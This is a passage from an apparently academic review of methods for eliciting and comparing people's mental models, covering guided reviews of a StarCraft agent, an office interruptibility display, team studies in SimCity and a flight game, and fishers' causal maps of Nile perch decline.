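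The review also seems to change what people think. Dodge and colleagues noticed that making a prediction first led students to form their own explanations of the agent's behaviour, which they count as a benefit. One student said that a question had made them wonder whether their own decision was better than the AI's. An earlier meta-analysis of 61 studies found that after-action reviews had a moderate benefit overall, but when researchers use a review to study what people think, the effects that help in training become a source of reactivity, as with other kinds of self-explanation. From the second time through the steps, participants have also seen the agent's explanation of an earlier decision, so their answers no longer show what they had worked out from watching it play.

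Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that their task concerned the depth and breadth of participants' mental models but "says little to nothing about their accuracy or usefulness".

### The one comparison with fewer prompts

Alan Fern, one of the researchers, says in AIhub's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022) that people's success at finding an agent's flaws varied widely when they could explore it freely. He took this as a sign that a structured process was important. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested such a process, the AAR/AI review, on 65 people who had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours but had never taken a class in AI. A coin toss put 33 of them in the group that used the review and 32 in the group that did not.

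Everyone watched a replay of the StarCraft game, knowing that the agent would lose and that their job was to find problems with it. The researchers had picked ten errors the agent had actually made and exaggerated those that were too small to notice easily. In one, the agent predicted that it would face two "immortals" (the most expensive troops) in the next round, although the enemy's only building for producing them could make just one per round.

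The replay paused at two decision points. Both groups predicted what the agent would buy, watched it act, and described what it had done. The review group also said why they thought it had made those decisions and what they would change. Both groups then saw the same diagram of the agent's reasoning, clicked on anything that looked wrong, and described the problem. They earned credit for marking the right place and for describing the error correctly.

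| Average per participant | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reported problems that were among the ten errors | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were statistically significant, the last one only just. On average, people with the review found about three times as large a share of the errors as people without it. Khanna and colleagues write that they were about six times as likely to find each error, but this figure is a ratio of odds. Even with the review, people missed more than three-quarters of the errors. Most of the problems they reported were not among the ten errors, but some of these reports may have reflected good reasons for disagreeing with the agent's strategy. The researchers had told participants, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem".

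Both groups got the same tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes and the same requests to predict and describe, so the experiment tested the combined effect of the other parts of the review. People in the review group answered "why" and "what changes" questions about every problem they marked, and they could give each problem a label. They also had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, while the comparison group could move around freely. Working row by row may account for much of the advantage, regardless of what people wrote. The review group may also have spent longer looking, because participants could take from 10 to 40 minutes at each decision point.

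The results don't suggest that the review made people more alike, although Fern's remark might lead one to expect that it would. The share of errors found varied more among people who used the review (a standard deviation of 16 percentage points) than among those who did not (10.5 points). But many people without the review found almost no errors, so their scores had little room to vary.

Khanna and colleagues give good evidence that a structured set of prompts and steps helps people say true things about an agent, but not that it helps them say what they already believed. Someone may realise that the prediction of two immortals is impossible only because they had to explain it.

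The fourth study that Hoffman and colleagues cite, *Why did my AI agent lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, 2021), looked at how to scale the review up for agents in more complex environments, using visual analytics (interactive graphics for exploring data). This could make guided reviews more practical, but the study doesn't compare guided with unguided reports.

### Six weeks with a display on the manager's door

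With strategy games, researchers can control what every participant sees, but participants watch for only an hour or two. In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) studied eight office workers for six weeks as they encountered an AI system in their ordinary work. The workers were in a university's human resources department, and none of them knew anything about programming or machine learning.

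The researchers put a screen outside each of four managers' offices. It showed how interruptible the manager was, on a scale from red to green. The software estimated this from signals such as typing, mouse movements, open windows and the sound of talking. During a three-month training phase, it had asked the managers once an hour how interruptible they were and learned which signals mattered. Half of the workers had a version of the screen that also listed up to three signals behind the current estimate.

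Each worker gave five interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, one before the screens went up and four more at intervals of about a week. The researchers had worried that people who mostly used office software wouldn't be able to say anything about how such a system worked. They therefore divided the question into four parts:

- What can the system sense?
- Which of these signals matter most?
- How does it turn them into an estimate?
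- How does this account fit what you have seen the display do?

The workers could also fill in a short on-screen survey when they visited a manager, and the interviewers used the answers to help the workers remember particular visits.

All eight participants gave an account in response to these questions. Two thought the system followed a simple series of rules, such as showing red if the manager was on the phone. Two thought it recognised what the manager was doing and looked this up in a list of activities ranked by importance. Three thought it compared the current level of activity with an average from the training phase, which was closest to the truth. The last believed the manager set the colour by hand. Some descriptions were quite sophisticated. One worker compared the process to a tree of yes-or-no questions, which is roughly what computer scientists call a decision tree.

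Over the six weeks, the workers named fewer signals that they thought the system could sense. The number of correct ones hardly changed (2.1 on average in the first week and 2.0 in the last), so most of what they dropped was wrong. Their reasons were not always good. One worker correctly ruled out cameras because they would be "too Big Brother". Another ruled out sound, which the system did use, because the display hadn't changed after she had a conversation in her manager's office.

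Participants mostly kept their beliefs about how the system reached its estimates, even when those beliefs were wrong. The interviewer asked the worker who thought the manager set the colour by hand why the display might be red while the manager was free. The worker suggested that the manager had finished something and not yet pressed the key. This worker's screen listed the signals behind each estimate, but the worker took them to be the manager's reasons for choosing the colour. The list didn't noticeably help the others who saw it either. Apart from sound, the new signals they learned about from the screen had nearly always disappeared from their explanations by the next interview.

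Tullio and colleagues discuss whether they can trust these interviews, citing Norman's warning that simply asking people about their mental models is less reliable than collecting evidence while they are doing something. They reply that the workers had to describe the whole system every time and kept giving the same basic structure. This is evidence of reliability, but people can also be consistent because they remember what they said a week ago. Some of the workers avoided discussing the display with colleagues for fear that it would be "cheating", so they apparently saw the interviews as a sort of test. The lists of signals may also have shrunk because people were tired of listing things by the fifth interview.

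The researchers could have checked for such effects by interviewing some workers only at the end. If those workers had described equally definite models, it would be more plausible that the models came from using the system rather than from the weekly questions. At the end of the study, several of the eight workers said they had little confidence in their accounts. People can evidently describe a system in detail and consistently over time without being convinced that their description is right, and a diagram of their model won't show these doubts unless the researcher also records them.

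Weekly interviews also leave time for people to forget what changed their minds. Block and Ragan proposed in 2020 that users write short entries about a system repeatedly while using it. The worker who ruled out sound could have written this down just after the conversation that convinced her, so the researchers would have known when and why her belief changed. But frequent entries would also make people think about the system far more often than usual, so researchers would again need some users who reported only at the end.

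### Whether the reports match what users believe

The best evidence that guided reports reflect individual people's understanding comes from the tank game, because Anderson and colleagues controlled what each group could learn. About half of the participants saw the bars showing what points the agent expected. This half included 36 of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was trying to maximise its long-term score. It also included all eight who noticed that the agent was too afraid of being penalised for harming its own side, a flaw left over from its training. If the prompts had merely led everyone to make up something plausible, the two halves should have made these points about equally often. (Some of the smaller differences could easily be chance. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent grew reckless when it was about to die, ten had seen the heat maps, which half of the participants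 did.)

Participants could have picked up these points from the bars without using them to predict what the agent would do. Many people who had seen the bars justified a prediction by guessing what the next set of bars would look like. Anderson and colleagues could not establish that the bars helped participants predict the agent's moves. Such a justification shows that the person has learned the language of the explanation, but not whether they made the prediction that way or found the reason afterwards.

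Sometimes the researchers could not tell which information a participant was referring to. One person who had seen the heat maps expected an attack on a small enemy fort with low health. The coders recorded this as a reading of the game itself, but the heat maps also covered size and health, so the idea may have come from them. Others wrote that an object was the "biggest threat", which could refer to its strength on the map or to a gut feeling. In the Oregon State studies, agreement between coders ranged from 76 to 90 per cent, depending on the study and the set of codes. This shows that the reports can be coded consistently, but it does not measure faithfulness, because coders working from the same few words can all misread what the person meant.

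Researchers can check their coding by showing participants the result. Tullio and colleagues drew a diagram of one worker's model, in which signals fed into a recogniser that picked an activity from the ranked list, and the worker confirmed it. This check guards against the researcher misunderstanding the participant, but less well against models that people put together during the interview, since someone who has just come up with an account will probably recognise it in a diagram.

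A test of faithfulness would need evidence of what people believed before anyone asked them. For a spam filter, this could be a record of what users did in the previous month, such as whether they checked the spam folder after a supplier changed its address. Researchers could then randomly assign half of the users to a guided review and ask the other half a single open question. If guidance helps people express their existing beliefs, the guided accounts should match earlier behaviour better than the answers to the open question do. If it mainly helps people work out how the filter operates, the guided accounts should describe the filter more accurately but match earlier behaviour no better, or worse.

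## Experiments giving the same people several structured methods

The studies of guided reflection compared people's accounts with the system itself, or with accounts from people who got fewer prompts. They did not test whether someone would describe an agent the same way in writing as in a diagram or a set of ratings. Psychologists have run such tests with structured methods, in which people usually work with concepts the researcher has chosen and give answers that are easy to quantify. Five of six comparisons found weak agreement or none.

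### Twenty driving terms

Evans and colleagues gave 36 people three tasks with the same twenty driving terms. Participants rated how closely each pair of terms was related, drew a concept map and sorted cards, in one of the six possible orders, assigned at random. The researchers then calculated the average correlation between different methods used by the same person, such as a driver's ratings and that driver's card sort. They also calculated the average correlation between different people using the same method, such as two drivers' card sorts.

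According to the paper's abstract, which gives no figure, agreement between methods was "very low" and lower than agreement between people. On average, then, a driver's card sort resembled another driver's card sort more than it resembled the same driver's concept map.

A simple model shows what this implies. Suppose that how strongly someone connects two terms depends on four independent things: what all drivers know (G), what this driver in particular believes (P), how the method leads everyone to answer (M), and everything else, including carelessness (E). If each is a share of the total variation, so that the four add up to 1, then:

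agreement between methods, same person = G + P

agreement between people, same method = G + M

With shares of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, for example, the two averages would be 0.2 and 0.4. The first average can be lower than the second only if P is smaller than M, so the choice of method affected the answers more than the driver's own beliefs did. A very low first average also means that G is small. Even things that most drivers know, such as the link between brakes and stopping, apparently did not appear consistently across the three tasks.

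Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the order of the two averages, because careless answers would also lower the agreement between people. The format of the answers could explain some of it. A card sort gives each pair of terms a 1 or a 0, while ratings can take many values. Suppose Ines rates three pairs 7, 5 and 1, and puts only the first pair in the same pile. Her answers are consistent, but the correlation between her ratings (7, 5, 1) and her card sort (1, 0, 0) is only 0.76. This difference in format limits the correlation between methods, but not between two people's card sorts. However, 0.76 is still much higher than a correlation described as "very low".

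Evans and colleagues also found that the order of the tasks affected the results. Some of the disagreement may therefore have arisen because earlier tasks influenced later ones, for example if drawing a map changed how people then sorted the cards.

This is the paper that Hoffman and colleagues cite as support for convergence.

*Convergence Or Divergence Of Expert Mental Models* (Fiore, Fowlkes and Martin-Milham, 2000) used different measures to study how instructors think about situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The measures agreed substantially on how closely the concepts were related, while different groups of experts agreed less. This is the reverse of the pattern among the drivers, and it shows that methods sometimes agree.

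It is less clear that the measures would agree as well for ordinary users. Instructors have had to work out what they think about their subject, so their views may be more settled than those of someone who only drives a car. Also, if the measures agreed on averages for groups of experts, individual errors would have largely cancelled out. A researcher who wants to know what one user believes can't rely on averaging across people to remove those errors.

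### Running a simulated city

Most of the other evidence comes from research on teams. Psychologists want to know whether team members share a mental model, because people who expect the same things can coordinate without much talking. *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* lists techniques including paired ratings, rating scales, card sorting, concept mapping, cognitive mapping and content analysis. Findings from these techniques can be compared only if the techniques agree.

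*Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability* tested this with 224 students in 56 teams of four. Each team acted as the council of an imaginary city in the computer game SimCity 4, with one member each in charge of finance, planning, public works and social welfare. After three rounds, a fake newscast announced an earthquake, and the teams took over a damaged version of the city for three more rounds. Before the last round, everyone answered three sets of questions about the same ten decisions, such as cutting spending, decreasing taxes and building power plants:

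- For the *networks*, they rated how related each pair of decisions was (45 ratings), and the researchers computed a Pathfinder network from each person's answers.
- For the *rankings*, they put the ten decisions in order of priority.
- For the *importance ratings*, they rated each decision on its own from 1 to 5.

Each method gave a team two scores. Similarity was the average agreement across the six pairs of teammates. Quality was the four members' average agreement with an expert answer. Three members of the research team who knew the game well settled on that answer together. The table shows how the six scores correlated across teams.

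| | Network similarity | Network quality | Ranking similarity | Ranking quality | Importance similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network quality | 0.37 | | | | |
| Ranking similarity | 0.42 | 0.08 | | | |
| Ranking quality | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0.63 | | |
| Importance similarity | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.02 | −0.07 | |
| Importance quality | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

Three of the cells show how closely the methods agree about the similarity between teammates. Teams whose members had similar networks also tended to have similar rankings (0.42) and, to a lesser extent, similar importance ratings (0.23). But how similarly teammates ranked the decisions was almost unrelated to how similarly they rated them (0.02).

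No two methods agree about both which teams are similar and which are good. Networks and rankings agree about which teams are similar, but they are unrelated on quality (−0.05). Rankings and importance ratings agree moderately on quality (0.37) but not about which teams are similar. Networks and importance ratings are nearly unrelated on quality (0.09).

The correlations between similarity and quality within a single method are higher, at 0.37 for networks, 0.63 for rankings and 0.62 for importance ratings. Some correlation is unavoidable, because if all four members give the expert answer, they also agree with each other. The researchers expected moderate correlations based on earlier studies, and considered only the 0.37 for networks moderate. They judged that rankings and importance ratings do not separate similarity from quality well enough.

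The other six cells compare different properties measured by different methods, so they should be low, and they are. Averaging each kind of cell makes the problem clear:

| What the two scores have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The method only | 0.54 |
| The property only | 0.18 |
| Neither | 0.11 |

Two methods agreed barely more when they measured the same property than when they measured different ones. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who introduced this kind of table in 1959, wanted the correlation between two methods measuring the same property to be higher than the correlations between different properties measured with the same method. None of the six relevant correlations meets this standard. The highest, 0.42, exceeds the same-method correlation for networks (0.37) but not the one for rankings (0.63).

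The abstract reports "little convergent and extensive discriminant validity", by which the researchers partly mean that the three methods' results were only weakly related. This is a success only if the methods were meant to measure different things.

The individual figures are imprecise, and less trustworthy than the overall pattern, because only 42 teams had complete rankings. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.13 to 0.64 for the figure of 0.42, and about −0.29 to 0.32 for the figure of 0.02. These intervals overlap, so the study can't establish that networks agree with rankings better than importance ratings do.

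### Which scores went with better performance

If methods disagree, a researcher might prefer the one that best predicts what people do. The city study recorded each city's final population and how quickly each team made three decisions that the earthquake had made urgent: building power plants, clearing damaged land and building hospitals. The researchers controlled for teams' gaming experience and their results before the earthquake.

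Only the network scores were related to either outcome. Similarity and quality together explained a further 12 per cent of the differences in speed and 11 per cent of the differences in population, mostly because of quality. The rankings and importance ratings each added 2 or 3 per cent, which could easily be chance. Teams with higher-quality networks reacted faster mainly when their members' networks were dissimilar, and quality made virtually no difference when the networks were very similar.

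The researchers suggest that networks did best because they show how a person's knowledge is organised, whereas an importance rating treats each decision separately. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), who combined 23 studies, likewise found that only methods that model this organisation predicted how teams worked together. (DeChurch was also one of the researchers in the city study.)

The networks' apparent advantage calls for caution because teams completed the measures after two of the three rounds that followed the earthquake. Teams took about 26 seconds on average to make the urgent decisions, so most had presumably made them by then. Good networks may have helped teams react quickly, but reacting quickly may also have helped teams form good networks, because they saw what worked. This is a little less of a problem for the final population result, because one round remained after the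 measures.

The researchers also tested each method separately and did not test whether networks predicted performance better than the other methods. Final population correlated at 0.33 with network quality and at 0.18 with importance quality. With so few teams, that difference doesn't show that one method is better.

### Flying in pairs

In the city study, participants judged how decisions were related in one method and how much the decisions mattered in the others. *Evaluating shared mental model measures*, a study from 2012, compared methods in which participants always judged how concepts were connected. Working in pairs, 192 students flew fighter planes against the computer in the game IL-2 Sturmovik. After some practice, they answered questions about eight concepts, including "find the enemy", "avoid enemy fire" and "protect your teammate".

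The students first put the eight concepts in the order the mission required them. (The researchers call this concept mapping, although it produces a single sequence rather than a web.) Partners got one point for each pair of concepts that appeared next to each other in the same order in both lists, up to a maximum of seven. Next, the students rated how related each pair of concepts was, from 1 to 7, and the researchers measured partners' similarity by correlating their ratings. Finally, the students made a causal map by rating how much each concept decreased or increased each of the others, from −3 to +3.

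The researchers scored the causal maps with a distance ratio:

distance ratio = sum of the differences between the partners' ratings / largest possible sum

The sum ignores whether a difference is positive or negative. Eight concepts require 56 ratings, because the effect of A on B is rated separately from the effect of B on A. Two ratings can differ by at most 6 points, so the largest possible sum is 6 × 56 = 336. Partners who differ by 2 points on every rating have a sum of 112 and a ratio of 112/336 = 0.33. A ratio of 0 means identical maps, and 1 means the partners gave opposite extreme ratings every time.

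Because a low distance ratio means high similarity, agreement between the ratings and the causal maps would produce a negative correlation. The correlation was −0.26, so similarity on one measure accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in the other. The order task was not significantly related to either.

The researchers then paired every student with everyone except their actual partner. This is a legitimate way to get more data, because two methods that measure the same kind of similarity should agree about any two people, including strangers. It produced 18,240 invented pairs, of which about 15,000 had usable scores on both measures. The correlation between ratings and causal maps fell to −0.16, and the correlation between ratings and the order task was 0.05. Both are statistically significant, but this means little because each student appears in 190 pairs, so the pairs aren't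 independent, and with thousands of pairs even a negligible correlation is significant.

The order task may have done badly because of its scoring. If one partner lists the concepts as A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H and the other as B, A, D, C, F, E, H, G, their rankings largely agree, with a correlation of 0.90. But they score 0 because no concept is directly followed by the same concept in both lists. Two random lists would share just under one such pair on average. The researchers raise a different problem, that a list forces an order on things pilots do at the same time, such as watching for enemy planes and avoiding fire.

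All the students did the tasks in the same order. The researchers put the causal map last because it was tedious and they thought people would be more willing to finish it by then. They acknowledge that tiredness may have affected the maps. They also suggest that the fixed order may have raised the correlations, in which case the methods agree even less than the results indicate. But tired students could also have filled in the maps carelessly and lowered the correlations, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

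### The question and the scoring formula

Participants made different judgements in the ratings and the causal maps, and the researchers scored the two with different formulas. The choice of formula can greatly affect how much two partners appear to agree. If one partner rates three pairs 1, 2 and 3 and the other rates them 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is perfect, but the distance ratio is 4/6, or 0.67, which suggests strong disagreement.

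To find out which difference was responsible, the researchers swapped the formulas, calculating a distance ratio for the ratings and a correlation for the causal maps. Scores for the same answers under two formulas agreed much more closely than scores for answers to different questions under the same formula. The researchers concluded that the kind of judgement people make matters more than the formula for similarity.

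A study by Schuelke and colleagues supports the same conclusion. *Mental Models and the Acquisition of a Complex Skill* (Munoz Galvez, 2014) reports that three scores based on people's ratings predicted individual performance about equally well: the ratings' coherence, the closeness of the person's network to an expert's, and the plain correlation with the expert's ratings. Munoz Galvez observes that the plain correlation does not really measure how knowledge is organised. This makes it harder to argue that the networks succeeded in the city game because they captured that organisation. Perhaps the benefit came from asking how decisions are related, however the researchers then analysed the answers.

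The formula swap is weaker evidence than it looks, however. If someone misreads a question or gets bored, the resulting errors stay the same when researchers apply a different formula to the same answers, but they differ when the person answers a second set of questions. Scoring one set of answers twice would therefore give closer agreement than comparing two sets, even if both sets asked about the same thing. A fairer comparison would have people give the same ratings twice, then measure how much lower the agreement was between the ratings and the causal maps. The swap also left out the order task, where the formula looks most doubtful.

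### How much of the disagreement could be noise

Rearranging the classical formula for the effect of random error gives a way to estimate how much agreement it hides:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Neither the city study nor the flight study reports how reliable its team scores were. If every score had a reliability of 0.60, which is fairly poor, the correction would divide each correlation by 0.60 (the square root of 0.60 × 0.60). The correlation between network similarity and ranking similarity would rise from 0.42 to 0.70, and the correlation between ranking similarity and importance similarity would rise from 0.02 to 0.03. The table applies this correction to all six comparisons from the city study.

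| Property | Methods | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Networks and rankings | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Similarity | Networks and importance ratings | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Similarity | Rankings and importance ratings | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Quality | Networks and rankings | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Quality | Networks and importance ratings | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Quality | Rankings and importance ratings | 0.37 | 0.62 |

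Noise could thus be hiding fairly strong agreement in two of the six cases, but it can't explain the weak agreement in the other four. For an observed correlation of 0.02 to reflect a true correlation of 0.70, both scores would need reliabilities of about 0.03, which would make them almost entirely noise and therefore useless. In the flight game, correcting for the reliabilities assumed earlier raises the correlation from 0.26 to 0.43, which is still modest.

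The correction also increases the uncertainty. The confidence interval was 0.13 to 0.64 around the uncorrected 0.42, and it becomes 0.22 to more than 1 around the corrected 0.70, so 0.70 is only a rough estimate.

The formula gives an impossible value of 1.05 (0.63 / 0.60) for similarity and quality within the rankings. Either the rankings are more reliable than 0.60, or the two scores share errors, which the formula does not allow for.

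Shared errors are likely because the researchers calculated both scores from the same answers. A team member who ranks the decisions carelessly will agree less with both teammates and the expert. Some of the high correlation within each method may therefore come from carelessness rather than from a lasting effect of the method on how people answer.

### Whether the methods measured different knowledge

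Another explanation, from *Evaluating shared mental model measures*, is that the three tasks concern sequence, similarity and cause, and people can agree about one and disagree about another. Suppose two pilots both rate "protect your teammate" and "destroy your target" as closely related. One thinks that protecting a teammate makes it easier to shoot down enemies, and the other thinks it takes time away from shooting. Their ratings match but their causal maps give the link opposite signs, even though both methods have recorded their views correctly.

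Banks and Millward (2007), in *Differentiating knowledge in teams*, studied a similar distinction, between team members' mental models and their procedural knowledge (knowing the steps of a task). According to *Evaluating shared mental model measures*, they measured mental models with paired ratings and procedural knowledge by the proportion of procedures that both members reported. The two measures were not significantly correlated, which suggested that they assess different things. But participants supplied their own concepts for the procedures, so the measures differed in content as well as method.

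Under this explanation, the methods can each be valid, but they are not interchangeable. If a list captures sequence and a causal map captures cause, a researcher cannot use one in place of the other. The 2012 study therefore advises researchers to state which kind of knowledge they are measuring.

The explanation doesn't fit all the results. In the city game, the rankings and the importance ratings measured almost the same thing, which was how much each decision mattered for the team's goal. If differences in knowledge were the main problem, these two methods should have agreed most. They did for quality (0.37), but for similarity they had the lowest correlation of the three pairs (0.02).

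The response format may explain the disagreement between the methods. A ranking forces people to separate all ten decisions, while someone giving importance ratings can call eight of them "very important". The correlation with a teammate's ratings then depends on the two decisions rated lower. So two methods can disagree even when they measure the same knowledge, and a researcher can't assume that a mismatch reveals something interesting about the user.

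### From team scores to one user's model

A similarity score leaves out what people believe. Suppose Ines and Omar both indicate in their ratings that clicks matter most to the spam filter, but both put the sender's address first in a ranking. Each method gives the pair a high similarity score, even though the two methods give different answers about what each person believes. High correlations in the team studies would therefore not have shown that the methods reveal the same mental model.

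Low correlations are also weaker evidence against the methods than they seem. An error by either partner changes a similarity score, so these scores are probably noisier than one person's answers. The teams also differed little on some measures, so small errors can easily change their ranking. Network quality, for example, averaged 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

Comparisons of individuals avoid these problems. Dorsey, Campbell and colleagues (1999), in *Assessing Knowledge Structures*, compared two methods in a computer-related training course. According to the 2012 study's summary, the methods were paired ratings and concept maps, and the researchers scored each person's accuracy against experts. Someone evaluating users' understanding of an AI system would do something similar. Scores from the two methods were positively correlated, but too weakly to indicate that the methods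 measure the same thing.

Dorsey and colleagues also found that the links between people's knowledge, experience and results after training varied with the set of concepts, so a researcher could use the same method with different concepts and get a different answer. Evans and colleagues usefully compared the content of each person's answers without first reducing it to a score for accuracy or similarity. Both studies of individuals found too little agreement between methods to justify substituting one for another.

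None of these tasks asked people to explain an AI system. The flight game had computer-controlled enemies, but its eight concepts were all actions for the pilot, and none concerned how the enemies chose their moves. The ten decisions in the city game were likewise actions for the council. Asking Ines the equivalent questions, about how to manage her inbox, would reveal little about how she thinks the filter works.

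The methods might agree more or less closely for AI systems. Students who had practised a game for an hour or two may not have formed settled views, whereas Ines has used her filter for years. Several methods might also reveal the same simple belief, such as Omar's idea that a click adds the sender to a list. But most users have never had to think about how a filter works, and may come up with a new answer for each task.

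## Interviews and writing compared with maps, drawings and card sorts

Methods that give everyone the same list of concepts mostly gave conflicting results, perhaps partly because the lists did not fit what people thought. People choose their own concepts in an interview or a freehand drawing, but this makes the answers harder to compare, because someone has to decide which remark corresponds to which part of the drawing.

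### Nile perch in words and pictures

Van den Broek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)*, asked 30 Tanzanian fishers on Lake Victoria why the stock of Nile perch had changed. Most had only been to primary school. An interviewer first spoke with each fisher for about nine minutes, asking whether the stock had changed, what had caused the change, which causes mattered most and whether the causes influenced each other.

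The fishers then made a map on a tablet, which took about 23 minutes. The tablet showed 15 pictograms of possible causes, with recorded descriptions so that nobody had to read. The researchers had chosen the causes from earlier interviews with 67 people, keeping those that came up in at least three interviews. The fishers decided whether each cause influenced the fish stock. They moved the pictograms of those that did to a drawing board and connected them to each other or to the fish, using thicker arrows for stronger influences.

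Fishers named 3.7 causes on average in the interview and put 8.9 in the map. Of the causes a fisher named in the interview, 78 per cent reappeared in the map (95 per cent confidence interval 70 to 85), and of the links, 55 per cent did (47 to 63). Van den Broek and colleagues concluded that the two methods tend to measure the same underlying mental model. They had predicted "broadly similar results" without saying how much overlap would count as similar.

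These percentages measure only how much of the interview reappeared in the map. If 78 per cent of the average 3.7 interview causes reappeared, that is about 2.9, or a third of the 8.9 causes in the average map. The overlap score used for Pathfinder networks divides the items shared by both methods by all the items either method elicited. Here it would be roughly 2.9 / (3.7 + 8.9 − 2.9) = 0.30 for causes and about 0.19 for links.

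Some of the overlap is also due to chance. If fishers had picked an average of 8.9 of the 15 pictograms at random, they would have included about 59 per cent of the causes from their interviews. The real figure is clearly higher, but this may be because fishers agreed with each other about the most important causes. Comparing each interview with other fishers' maps would show how much of the match was specific to the individual.

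It is unclear whether the fishers already held all the beliefs in their maps. Van den Broek and colleagues suggest that interviews put more strain on memory, but also that fishers may have felt obliged to use many pictograms or may have made up the model on the spot. They also suggest that the interview had started people thinking, but this seems unlikely to be the main reason, because 185 other fishers who made maps without an interview included even more causes, 11 on average. One participant said of the mapping task, "It made me aware of the many things that influence the Nile perch", which suggests that he learned something from the pictograms.

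The interview always came first because the pictograms would have given fishers ideas for their answers. The researchers had considered comparing the tablet with a paper version, but expected people to copy their first map to appear consistent. The wish to appear consistent could also have raised the agreement between the interview and the map, though probably by less.

Among the 185 fishers, those with more education included more causes in their maps. The researchers count this as further evidence that the tool works, because earlier studies had linked education to more complex mental models. But the more educated fishers may just have been more comfortable with a tablet, and the number of causes in a map does not show whether the fisher believes in them.

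### Why some maps contain more

*Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field* (Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown, 2004) compared two ways of making causal maps. In the pairwise method, participants judge whether one concept influences the other for each pair of concepts. In the freehand method, they draw whatever links they think of. The pairwise maps were more elaborate, but participants found the pairwise task harder, less engaging and less representative of their thinking.

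A pairwise map can be elaborate because it contains mistakes. Twelve concepts require 132 judgements, since each pair is judged in both directions. Suppose someone believes in 12 of these links and carelessly says yes to 12 of the other 120. Their map will have 24 links, half of which they don't believe in. A freehand map has the opposite weakness, because people leave out links that they would endorse if asked. Participants felt better represented by the freehand maps, although boredom with the pairwise task may have influenced that judgement.

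Drawing does not in itself seem to produce richer models than talking. Jones, Ross and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting mental models*, studied how people think about creeks, using either a spoken interview or a drawing task with spoken commentary. The choice of task had minimal effect on the models people expressed. As van den Broek and colleagues point out, people in that study supplied their own concepts in both tasks. The fishers' maps may therefore have been richer because of the ready-made pictograms. (The two tasks at the creek also had talking in common, which should have made their results more alike.)

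Jones and colleagues found that the place where they held a session affected people's models more than the task did. They held some sessions beside a creek and others in people's homes. Models from the creek contained more concepts and were more specific, while those from home were typically more generic and had denser connections. Similarly, Ines might describe particular senders and subject lines if she has her spam folder open, and "suspicious emails" if she does not. Two interview studies of the same filter could therefore disagree because of where they took place.

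### Written answers turned into networks

In *Evaluating mental models in mathematics* (Gogus, 2013), 22 students and four instructors of a university course on differential equations described how they would approach complex problems. For each problem, they drew a concept map and then wrote a text. Software converted the text into a network of terms and compared both the map and the network with reference models on six measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

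Maps and texts gave significantly different average scores on five of the six measures. Maps scored higher for overall structure (by 0.44), density of connections (0.39) and size (0.26), while texts scored higher for matching terms (0.11) and matching propositions (0.01). Scores for the sixth measure, "graphical matching", which reflects the range of a person's knowledge, were similar, differing by 0.05. Gogus concluded that the tool seems to influence what it elicits.

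Differences between averages don't show whether the methods agree about individuals. Two methods can rank the students in the same order or in opposite orders, whether or not their averages differ. To test convergence, Gogus would have needed to correlate the students' scores across methods, or count how many ideas in each student's map also appeared in that student's text.

Neither method's scores differed significantly between instructors and students. Gogus takes this as a sign that the two groups think differently, but a non-significant result only means that the test did not detect a difference. With four instructors, it could easily have missed a large one.

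Software can handle people's own wording badly, as in the scores for terms. Students' maps averaged 0.85 for structure but only 0.02 for terms, so they were shaped much like the reference but shared almost none of its labels. The measure of propositions requires an exact match, which Gogus considers too severe. A student could describe the right step in different words and get no credit.

The choice of software also affects the maps produced from writing. Kim (2012), in *Assessment Technologies for Adaptive Instruction*, used three procedures to turn the same written answers into concept maps. ALA-Reader works from a list of terms set in advance. T-MITOCAR, which Gogus also used, builds a network from the text's own words. The third procedure, which Kim used as the benchmark, is designed to preserve the descriptions of how concepts are related. It produced the most descriptive maps, and ALA-Reader's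 maps correlated with them more strongly than T-MITOCAR's did. The abstract does not give the strength of either correlation.

Everyone had finished writing before the analysis began, so any differences between Kim's maps came from the procedures rather than the writers. Procedures may also explain some of the gap between maps and texts in Gogus's study. ALA-Reader's closer match with the benchmark doesn't prove that it is more accurate, because the benchmark was itself one of the methods being tested.

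### Deciding when two answers match

Human coders can recognise different wordings of the same idea, but they don't always agree. In the study of fishers, two coders agreed on 72.7 per cent of codes across 20 interviews, below the usual standard of 80 per cent, and settled the rest by discussion. They worked from transcripts translated from Kiswahili, and the fishers had often expressed themselves unclearly.

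Some fishers used "illegal fishing" and "destructive fishing gears" interchangeably, so the coders treated them as one cause. Van den Broek and colleagues acknowledge that the terms may not have meant the same thing to every fisher. If a fisher thought of them as two causes, the coding left out part of that fisher's mental model.

The coders also sorted the interviews into the 15 causes shown on the tablet, using the tablet's definitions. This made the comparison possible, but it also made the interviews look more like the maps. The coders dropped 13 mentions of four causes that had no pictogram, such as fish migration. If each mention had counted as a cause missing from the map, agreement would have been about 70 per cent instead of 78.

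When both methods are free-form, there is no set list of categories to sort the answers into, but judges can rate how similar two maps are overall. Hodgkinson criticised such ratings in research on managers' thinking, and argued for methods with some elements common to all participants. *On trees and triviality traps* replies that the problems he raised did not affect the research question at issue. Both positions are reasonable, because an overall rating preserves people's own concepts but doesn't show what the judge counted as similar, while common elements make the comparison clearer but limit what people can express.

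Two answers from the same person can fail to match in three ways:

- In a contradiction, they cannot both be true. Ines says in an interview that the filter ignores the wording of a message, then draws an arrow from "wording" to "filter's decision".
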